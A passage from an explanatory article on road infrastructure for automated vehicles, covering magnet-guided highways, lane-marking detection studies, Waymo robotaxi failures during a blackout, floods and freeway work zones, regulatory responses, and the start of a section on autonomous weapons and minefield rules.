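The car needs this advance notice because a magnetometer senses only the piece of road beneath it. Thorpe and colleagues describe four driverless trucks that had no such notice at WesTrack, a 2.9 km oval in Nevada, where they followed a buried cable to wear out samples of asphalt. The trucks drove more than 800,000 km, but they overshot at the start and end of every bend. Where workers had laid the cable slightly crooked, the trucks swayed at the same spot on each lap and wore grooves in the pavement, and the operators eventually had to repave that section and replace the cable.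 A lane in which every vehicle follows exactly the same line may therefore need repairs sooner than one where drivers wander a little.

Chan and Tan therefore required each magnet to be installed within 15 mm of the intended line and neighbouring magnets to form a smooth curve. In Japanese trials with wider spacing, performance on tight bends and at high speed began to deteriorate when the magnets were 4 m apart.

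### Why the automated highway was not built

The magnets worked in rain and snow but could not reveal a fallen ladder in the lane. PATH planned to keep obstacles out with barriers and vehicle load inspections. It also planned to lock drivers out of the controls in a platoon, since human reactions are too slow for the short gaps between vehicles.

Failures were harder to plan for. If the radio link between the Buicks failed, some gaps widened to as much as 15 m. If a steering or brake actuator failed, the system would prompt the driver to intervene. At 65 mph, a car covers 15 m in about half a second, so a driver would have had little chance of preventing a collision. California PATH argued that cars so close together would at least hit one another gently, because they would have no time to build up a large difference in speed.

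The main attraction was capacity. A platoon of eight 5 m cars with 6.5 m gaps is 85.5 m long, and the next platoon follows 60 m behind it. At 65 mph, about 5,700 cars an hour pass a given point. PATH subtracted a quarter to allow for cars joining and leaving, which left 4,300, compared with about 2,000 in an ordinary lane.

*National Automated Highway System Research Program*, a review by the US Transportation Research Board, found that the technology did nothing about the congested city streets where the extra cars would end up. A reserved lane would also have made congestion worse at first, because few cars would have been automated (the 1997 demonstration had 21). Suppose a busy highway has three lanes in each direction and each lane carries 2,000 cars an hour. Reserving one lane leaves room for 4,000 ordinary cars an hour, so total traffic drops unless at least 2,000 automated cars an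 hour, a third of all the traffic, use the reserved lane.

The US Department of Transportation stopped funding the consortium soon after the demonstration because budgets were tight and it preferred safety devices that could reach drivers sooner. The review committee agreed with the decision, and Menzies gives its reasons in *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*: seven years was too short to develop and select a full design, the consortium had to both promote automated highways and judge them impartially, and its need for consensus made it slow to change course.

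Magnets stayed in use where one operator controlled both the route and the vehicles. California and Arizona used them to keep snowplows in lane when snow hid the road, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation. On a one-mile stretch in San Leandro, California, a magnet-guided bus pulled in to its stops with 1 cm accuracy, according to METRO Magazine, and researchers said that such steering could narrow a bus lane from 12 feet to 10. Aichi Steel (2021) has marketed magnets, spaced 2 m apart, for buses and trucks in Japan. In one layout, every fifth magnet has a radio tag that supplies location information, so the system does not have to encode a position bit by bit.

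### Lines that cameras can read

On the same stretch of I-15, Carnegie Mellon University's cars and buses instead used cameras to follow features the road already had. In 1995, one of the university's cars had steered itself from Washington, D.C., to San Diego except for about 50 miles, according to *Look, Ma, No Hands!* (Wu, 1997). Ten of the miles it did not steer were freshly paved and did not yet have enough lane markings.

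Most new cars now depend on painted lines in the same way. Lane keeping assist, which steers a car back when it drifts, came with 86% of cars of the 2023 model year in the United States. A camera finds a line mainly from the edge between light paint and dark road. Engineers measure how strongly the two differ as

contrast = (brightness of line − brightness of road) ÷ (brightness of line + brightness of road)

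A line twice as bright as the road has a contrast of 0.33, and an invisible line has a contrast of 0.

Rain greatly reduces the contrast between markings and road, because a film of water covers the markings' reflective surface. Structured markings have a raised pattern that lets water drain away. In *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024) compared structured markings with flat lines on an Austrian test track that had a rain simulator and a lamp that produced glare. The table gives the contrast in the camera's images and how often open-source driving software detected the lines.

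| Condition | Contrast, flat | Contrast, structured | Detected, flat | Detected, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, night | 0.59 | 0.66 | 87% | 84% |
| Rain, day | 0.06 | 0.09 | 71% | 81% |
| Wet road and glare, night | 0.02 | 0.08 | 56% | 87% |
| Rain and glare, dusk | 0.03 | 0.02 | 53% | 39% |

The software detected structured lines much better on a wet road at night, but it failed to detect either kind of line in rain and glare at dusk. Higher contrast did not improve detection in dry conditions. The software also uses edges and other features of the road, and Certad and colleagues could not find a minimum contrast that would guarantee detection. A highway authority therefore can't certify a road as readable by measuring only the contrast of its markings. Certad and colleagues want structured markings to be compulsory, but two of the four researchers work for a manufacturer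 of marking materials, and the study tested one program on one track, which is weak evidence for a rule covering every road.

Wider lines help because they cover more pixels in a camera's image. If the image has 20 pixels per degree, a line 4 inches (10 cm) wide covers about 2.3 pixels at a distance of 50 m, and a 6-inch line covers 3.4. Wider lines also help human drivers. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) cites a 2010 eye-tracking study suggesting that wider edge lines on bends leave drivers more time to look at other things.

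The eleventh edition of the US manual on traffic signs and markings, published in December 2023, added a part on automated vehicles. It recommends lines at least 6 inches wide on freeways, where 4 inches had long been acceptable, and dark borders to make white lines stand out on pale concrete. It also advises against raised dots in place of paint. California's highways had such dots in 1997, and Carnegie Mellon's software had to follow pavement joints and the edge of the shoulder as well as the dots.

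Good lane markings don't prevent every detection error. For *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024) recorded production cars on public roads before, during and after the state repainted the markings. The cars stopped detecting lane lines where the colour or type of marking changed, where an object lay on the line and where the lane was very wide. They also misidentified a pavement joint and a raised kerb as lane lines. In one case, a car took three seconds to detect the line again, which at 100 km/h is 83 m of road. Anyone with paint or stickers can also create a false line deliberately.

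Drivers often get no warning when the car loses track of the lane. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, analysed 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 models from three manufacturers. They had no access to what the carmakers' software detected through the camera, so they compared the dashboard display with the confidence of a separate vision system and with the driver's steering effort. They used a statistical model to estimate how often each of the three was right, based on how they agreed and disagreed. The display showed "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds when the lines were hard to perceive. When the display wrongly indicated no problem and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds.

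In the model, the three signals go wrong independently. But low sun could dazzle both cameras at once, which would probably make the display even less reliable than estimated. Missing warnings make worn paint more dangerous. Car makes differed widely in how often they reported a lost lane, so carmakers could probably improve the warnings without any change to the road.

### Orange lines at roadworks

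Roadworks are difficult for cameras and have caused problems for robotaxis, because crews shift the lanes and the old lines remain faintly visible beside the new ones. The California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) and San Diego's regional planning agency are piloting orange lines next to the white ones on 4.1 miles (6.6 km) of Interstate 5 between Carlsbad and Oceanside, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Orange is not an approved color for lane lines, so Caltrans needed federal permission for the test. Crews will remove the orange lines when the work ends.

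Purdue University studied orange lines before the California pilot. Sözcü reports that crashes from lane departures fell by 74% at Purdue's test sites and that average speeds fell by about 4 mph. Slower traffic could account for some of the drop in crashes. Purdue also found that cars with driver assistance detected the orange lines 100% of the time. This shows that the new colour does not confuse them. Researchers would need to know how often the same cars failed to detect white lines alone to show that orange helps. Caltrans is using cameras on I-5 to study how the lines affect machine vision.

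### Reserved lanes and roads with sensors

Completely separating a vehicle from other traffic makes its task much simpler. In Adelaide and Essen, O-Bahn buses run between concrete rails, and rollers beside the front wheels steer them mechanically, without computers or magnets. Thorpe and colleagues judged that this works well with one entrance, one exit and a well-maintained fleet that is unlikely to break down and block the way.

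A freight bridge in Texas comes close to meeting those conditions. AllianceTexas, a 27,000-acre development near Fort Worth, is building three lanes over a public road to connect a rail terminal with a container depot. The bridge costs $20 million, and an automated gate will keep ordinary traffic off it, according to Land Line's *Texas going big with autonomous infrastructure* (2026). The developer expected to complete it in late 2026. Trucks using it will not have to cross or join traffic on the road below. Because the bridge takes trucks off public roads, it should also pay off with human drivers. The investment therefore does not depend on when driverless trucks arrive.

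In March 2025, Japan began giving automated trucks priority in one lane of the Shin-Tomei Expressway from 10 pm to 5 am on weekday nights, along about 100 km between Numazu and Hamamatsu. Roadside equipment sends the trucks warnings of obstacles and roadworks ahead, and information to help them merge. Giving the trucks priority at night inconveniences other drivers little because the road is quieter then. Other vehicles can still enter the lane, so the trucks have to cope with cars that cut in.

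Michigan has added sensors to a road that remains open to ordinary traffic. In 2024, its transport department and the company Cavnue opened a three-mile (4.8 km) pilot on Interstate 94, the first part of a planned corridor of about 39 miles between Ann Arbor and Detroit. Sensors on poles track traffic and hazards, and the system can send this information to suitably equipped vehicles. China has a much larger programme. In July 2024, its government selected 20 cities and groups of cities for trials of "vehicle-road-cloud integration" that run until 2026. Cameras and radar at junctions feed a shared computer system, which sends cars information on traffic lights and on road users they may not be able to see.

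Because of its position, a roadside sensor on a pole can detect some hazards before a car's own sensors have a clear view of them. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Building Geofences to Speed AV Adoption* gives the examples of a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars and traffic joining from a side road. If the warning arrives two seconds earlier, a car at 50 km/h has 28 m more in which to brake.

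The information also has to be current and complete. If the message takes half a second to arrive, the car will have moved 7 m and the pedestrian nearly a metre. A pedestrian whom the sensor misses produces no warning, as with a warehouse worker who isn't wearing the tagged vest. The car therefore has to be safe without the roadside equipment, which can let it drive faster or more smoothly but can't replace the car's own sensors.

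European researchers in a project called INFRAMIX proposed five classes of road according to the support they give automated vehicles:

- E: no digital support, so the vehicle has to read the lines and signs itself.
- D: a digital map that includes the road signs.
- C: live digital information, such as changing speed limits and roadworks.
- B: roadside sensors that detect the traffic and share what they find.
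- A: a control system that also guides individual vehicles, for instance by advising them on speed and gaps.

The classes would let a carmaker include a requirement such as "class C or better" in a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). However, they rank roads by data, so a class E road may have clearer painted lines than a class B road and may be safer for a car that steers by camera.

### The cost per kilometre and who pays first

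Fitting a lane with magnets appears to cost far less than building a new one. Chan and Tan's illustrative budget for one mile of lane includes 1,341 magnets at $1 each and $10,000 for installation. Wu reports that a new lane cost an average of about $50 million per mile in 1997.

| Work | Per mile of lane | Per kilometre of lane |
|---|---|---|
| Installing magnets | $11,341 | $7,050 |
| Building a new lane | $50 million | $31 million |

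At these prices, equipping a lane with magnets costs about 1/4,400 as much as building one. If platoons doubled a lane's capacity, magnets would be a far cheaper way to add capacity than a new lane. But the budget applies only if the authority already has a lane to spare, and it excludes barriers, inspections and upkeep. The magnets also handle only one part of driving, finding the lane.

Thorpe and colleagues put the US road network at 4 million miles, of which 100,000 are limited-access roads such as freeways. Putting magnets in one lane each way would cost about $2.3 billion on the limited-access roads and $91 billion on the whole network. Crashes also happen on rural roads, but they considered major works on all of those roads infeasible. They thought magnets might make sense on the relatively few miles of crowded urban freeway.

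The cost per car is highest when few cars are equipped to use the lane. Magnets for one lane of the 7.6-mile I-15 route would cost about $86,000 in this budget. That is less than $9 per car if 10,000 equipped cars use the lane, but $8,600 per car if only ten do. Few people will buy an equipped car before there are roads for it, and few authorities will equip a road until people own such cars. Terry Quinlan, who managed the 1997 demonstration, called this a "chicken or the egg" dilemma. A mine or port can avoid it because the same company buys the trucks and prepares the road.

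Cameras and other onboard sensors avoid the dilemma, since each buyer pays for one car that works on existing roads straight away. But perception becomes much harder, because the car has to recognise worn lines, unusual junctions and other people's mistakes, and its maker has to test it against all of them. At the 1997 demonstration, Honda tried to combine the two approaches with cars that could steer by magnets or by camera, depending on the road. This gives the car a second way to find its lane, but the maker has to pay for both systems, and the car still has to rely on the camera alone where there are no magnets.

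The leading developers have built vehicles for existing roads. Waymo's robotaxis and Aurora's trucks carry their own sensors and detailed maps, and Land Line reports that Aurora's driverless trucks had passed 100,000 miles by October 2025. But developers choose favourable roads. State Highway 130 in Texas has 41 miles of light traffic, and its operator wants to make it a nationally recognised route for automated freight, according to SlashGear's *America's Fastest Highway Could Become A Hotbed For Driverless Semis* (2026). The light traffic makes driving simpler, but the speed limit of 85 mph (137 km/h) leaves a truck less time to react.

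In its strategy of September 3, 2026, the US Department of Transportation says automated vehicles should operate safely on existing infrastructure. It does not expect road owners to make special capital investments for these vehicles in the foreseeable future, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The department also expects human drivers to share the roads for a long time with automated vehicles, which weakens the case for giving these vehicles their own lane.

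The strategy does include some cheaper changes to the road's surroundings. The department plans to revise the manual on signs and markings again, make traffic rules machine-readable, and share live data about closures and shifted lanes on interstate highways. This order of priorities is sensible because a car that receives notice of a closure an hour beforehand can take another route, and if the notice never arrives, the car is no worse off than it is today.

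Better paint has the strongest case because it helps every driver immediately, but it has to be maintained. Certad and colleagues endorse a European industry recommendation to renew lines when their reflectivity falls below 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux in the dry or 35 in the wet. Authorities often leave lines in use long after they have worn away, so a car on a public road has to be able to cope with worn lines.

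## Robotaxis on city streets that their operators do not control

Robotaxi companies change almost nothing about the roads they use. They choose which streets to drive on and when, and they withdraw their cars if conditions get too bad. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, leads the business in the United States. It served 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo does not control the power companies that keep the traffic lights working, the contractors who close lanes or the police officers who direct traffic by hand.

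### What the operator can choose

Waymo's strongest control is limiting where its cars can drive. They plan routes only along streets the company has approved. Until November 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 service areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

In *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs explains that within the service area, the cars continually compare readings from cameras, radar and lidar with detailed maps loaded in advance. If the map gives the position of a traffic light, the software doesn't have to search the whole scene for it. Waymo can also keep its cars off a street by marking it as closed on the map, so that they plan routes around it.

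The company can also limit its hours, run fewer cars or suspend service before a storm. If a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, the car sends a request to remote staff, who advise it but do not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

These choices limit the range of conditions a car meets, but those conditions can still change. Traffic signals can suddenly fail at a junction where Waymo's cars have driven safely for months. A mining company orders its own roadworks, but Waymo has to learn about street changes from a city, a contractor or its own cars.

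### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, though, a car sent a request to remote staff and waited for them to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

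Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to their depot because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

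A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute (these figures are invented). If 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one waits 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes. On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are mostly unrelated, since a double-parked van on one street doesn't make a junction across town harder to cross. The blackout, however, made many cars send the same request at once.

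Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars must have stopped more than once, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some were unrelated to dark signals, since the count includes ordinary traffic jams. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand.

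The stopped cars did the most harm where they blocked emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another car blocked the street at the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it before more engines could get in. A third car delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

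The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautioned that its records don't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, which prevents new trips but doesn't clear cars already stopped in junctions.

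Waymo staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, and an automatic alert warns them when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. This is a sensible change because one decision about a region can replace hundreds of identical decisions about junctions. It also removes a human check from each crossing, so the cars have to handle dark signals well enough on their own.

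The repair only addresses power cuts. An earthquake would block streets with rubble and might cut the mobile network that connects the cars to their staff. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants them to require backup remote staff. Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each remote worker supports, so outsiders can't easily judge how large a surge in requests for help the company could handle.

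### Water on the road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator and which covered 3,791 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, so it can carry out a recall without bringing any of them to a garage.

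The car detected the hazard but did not stop safely. Cameras and lidar can locate the surface of floodwater much more easily than they can measure its depth. Stopping in a traffic lane is also risky, but driving into deep water can cause a complete loss of control.

Waymo first responded on the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. A final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May.

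Restrictions of this kind work only if they take effect before streets flood. In Atlanta that spring, the water rose before the official alert, so a pause triggered by the alert would have come too late for cars already on the road. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

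Waymo could pause service earlier, when heavy rain is forecast. But if only one such forecast in ten leads to flooded streets, the company would suspend service nine times unnecessarily for each flood it avoided. Passengers would have to find another way home in the rain, often with a human driver who faces the same flood risk. It may be better to close only the streets most likely to flood, which requires a map of low-lying roads and blocked drains.

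Before a storm on November 18, 2026, Waymo tracked the weather and reduced its Bay Area fleet. One of its cars still blocked a flooded San Francisco junction and another became disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo paused the service at about 11 am. Running fewer cars reduces the number likely to meet a flood, but each remaining car still has to recognise deep water and stop before entering it.

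### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars entered closed freeway work zones 13 times in April and May 2026. On April 11, one car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a planned work zone. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

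On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that moves through a gap in the cones to avoid a truck may endanger people working behind the cones.

Those causes need different remedies. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a company with complete information could have put them on its map beforehand. A map entry helps less once a car has reached the cones and its software ranks another hazard as more urgent. The cars could also enter closures at high speed. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers 100 m in about 3.4 seconds, which leaves road workers little time to get out of the way. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights, and that police chased it.

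Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the update. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the robotaxis' return in late July.

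The entries continued in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes how on November 6 Waymo tightened its limits on where the cars could drive, but three more entered a coned-off work zone on November 9. Waymo added further restrictions on November 10 and 11.

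These failures suggest that Waymo lacked a complete list of closures and that its software could not reliably handle closures without one. A highway authority could supply the list by publishing live data on every closed lane, as the US Department of Transportation plans to do for interstate highways. The software would still have to handle emergency closures and crews who start early or place their cones differently from the plan.

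### Police instructions and the freeway ban

Also on November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while others clear debris or a crash ahead. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past before an officer blocked it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

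A map can't include a traffic break in advance, because officers create it on the move and it may last only minutes. The robotaxi has to infer from the patrol car's flashing lights and weaving that it should not overtake, even if the lane beside the patrol car is empty.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger service. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited their repeated entries into work zones. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

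Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first dealt with cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo said that none of the 11 entries in October and November caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

The second recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car correctly stopped at a junction on an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the instruction to stop but did not keep following it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo fixed the fault before filing the recall and said it knew of no other crash with the same cause.

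Some Waymo cars had made a similar mistake at school buses in 2025. They stopped for the flashing red lights but set off again before the lights went out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A test that only checks whether a car stops would miss both faults. The test has to continue until the officer signals traffic to go or the bus's red lights go out, with other vehicles passing while the car waits.

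The freeway ban restricts the service area, which is the control Waymo itself uses. It keeps the cars away from closed freeway lanes and freeway traffic breaks without waiting for better software. But Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that trips become longer and may cost more. The cars also spend more time among pedestrians and cyclists, and at junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The restriction is still justified while the company cannot show that its cars stay out of areas where people are working on foot.

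### Electronic exclusion zones

On July 8, 2026, the head of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles. NHTSA (2026) had recorded cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". A large city has fires and road crashes every day, so developers can reasonably be expected to test for them.

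The letter did not name a company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that it was aimed at Waymo. The letter set no performance standard and created no binding rule (Mondaq, 2026). NHTSA asked developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not fix the problem.

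California already had stricter rules. Since July 1, it has required companies to answer a dedicated emergency hotline within 30 seconds, install two-way voice communication in each vehicle and comply with emergency geofencing, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). Emergency geofencing uses a boundary drawn on a digital map to keep automated vehicles out of an area without a physical barrier.

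Kevin Mullin, a congressman from California, proposed similar rules for the whole country in July 2026. His bill would let public officials close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours, and companies would have to comply within two minutes. It would also require a hotline answered within 30 seconds and let the government fine companies that disobey. According to PolicyRisk, a vehicle inside a closed area could move only to leave it, and NHTSA would decide later how officials send closure notices and how companies receive them.

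In outline, a notice has to pass through four steps:

1. A dispatcher or an officer at the scene chooses the area and sends it to each company.
2. The company checks that the notice is genuine and matches the area to streets on its map.
3. The company sends the closed streets to its cars over the mobile network.
4. Cars outside the area plan new routes, and cars inside it leave.

Software could complete the middle steps in seconds. If staff have to read each message first, the backlog in a large emergency can delay the zone along with everything else.

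Delay matters because fire engines arrive quickly. During the blackout, the first engine reached the substation two minutes after dispatch. If a zone had been sent at dispatch and the company had used its full two minutes to comply, the zone would have taken effect just as that engine arrived. A car travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so a robotaxi more than a kilometre away when a dispatcher sends the notice can reach the fire before its company has to comply.

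The actual delays that day were much longer. Dispatchers sent companies "avoid the area" messages about a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 and 5:37 pm. The first fire crew arrived at 5:36, but a Waymo car blocked another crew. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 to ask the company to remove the car and was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message. If the scene stayed active for an hour, a zone that took effect after 21 minutes would cover nearly two-thirds of that time but miss the period when engines were arriving and a clear road mattered most.

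A faster response alone would not have solved every problem that day. An exclusion zone keeps cars from driving into an area, but it can't free a car that is waiting for remote advice or has broken down. The car blocked the ambulance that lost 40 minutes on its way to the patient, on a street that a zone around its destination might not have covered. Officials would also need to close the approach roads, and the company would still need people who can retrieve a car quickly.

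Exclusion zones are better suited to planned events, since officials know the place and time in advance. San Francisco now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Potter and Rivers both cite the first figure alongside the company's recalls. If these estimates are roughly right, taking all of Waymo's cars off the road would probably cause more injuries.

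Waymo compares its crash rate per mile driven with nobody at the wheel to a human benchmark, which is based on police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. Its researchers weight the benchmark towards the places where its cars drive most, since a busy city centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. They also raise the human count of injury crashes, because people don't report all of them to the police.

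These adjustments make the comparison fairer, but it then depends on Waymo's assumptions. If the company overestimates how many human crashes go unreported, its cars look safer than they are. The human benchmark includes driving in storms during which Waymo suspends its service, old cars with worn brakes, and drunk and exhausted drivers. This benchmark is appropriate for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent, but it is a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver in the United Nations rules.

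Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to affect the percentage. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two, a reduction of 95%. If the cars' true average over that distance were five, they would still have two or fewer about one time in eight. The true reduction would then be 87.5%, so the 95% figure would be too high, but the cars would still be far safer than human drivers.

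Independent analysis supports at least the direction. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Raw counts can therefore mislead. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by November 19. Without each company's mileage, this count mostly shows that Waymo has the largest fleet.

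Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision, such as the delayed ambulance or a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone. Such incidents still affect drivers, passengers and city staff. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and Cummings puts the average time to resolve such a delay at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo.

### How a low average can hide repeated failures

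A robotaxi can crash far less often than human drivers overall and still crash much more often than they do in a few unusual conditions. The failure-rate formula from the opening section shows how. In this invented example, one mile in a thousand involves something like a closed lane or a flooded street, and for simplicity, human drivers crash at the same rate in all conditions.

| Conditions | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
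|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Unusual | 0.1% | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| All | 100% | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The robotaxi has 83% fewer crashes than a human driver overall, even though it crashes 20 times as often as a human driver in unusual conditions. If these conditions made up 1% of its miles, for instance after an expansion into a stormier region, its average would rise to about 0.35 crashes per million miles. That is still 65% below the human rate, but it is double the robotaxi's previous rate, with no change to the software.

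Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, so an event that occurs on one ride in a million will happen about every two weeks. Its cars share software, so several can make the same mistake at the same closure, as seven did in one day in May. But shared software also lets Waymo correct a fault across the whole fleet in about two weeks.

None of the 11 autumn work-zone entries ended in a collision, but this is weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11, so the record can't rule out a rate that high. Safe miles on ordinary streets don't make the estimate of the work-zone collision rate more precise.

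Regulators therefore need crash rates for the service as a whole and separate failure rates for closures, floods, dark signals and emergency scenes. To calculate these, they need to know how often the cars meet each condition, including the times they handle it correctly. Waymo has reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which is a useful start, but the company would also have to report how many crossings involved a long wait, how long each wait lasted and whether the car blocked anyone.

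## Weapons confined to marked or emptied areas

An army can fence off or empty an area before it switches on an automatic weapon, much as a mining company closes a pit to visitors. But the army has less control over the area than the company has over its pit, because an enemy is trying to take the ground and civilians may live there.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It doesn't have to contain AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that sensors measure something such as heat, weight or movement, and the weapon fires when the readings match a stored description called a target profile. The person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

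*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, calls landmines arguably one of the oldest and crudest forms of autonomous weapon. A mine's target profile may be only a weight on a pressure plate, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier. Nobody can supervise a buried mine or call it back, so the main protection is to keep people out of the mined area.

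### The duty to fence a minefield

States first agreed to limits of this kind for sea mines. Under a 1907 convention, a drifting mine had to become harmless within an hour of leaving its owner's control, and a moored mine as soon as it broke loose.

The main rules for land are in Amended Protocol II, which states adopted in 1996. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. An army that lays long-lived anti-personnel mines has to:

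- mark the edge of the area with durable signs that a civilian can see before entering;
- fence the area or keep civilians out by some other effective means;
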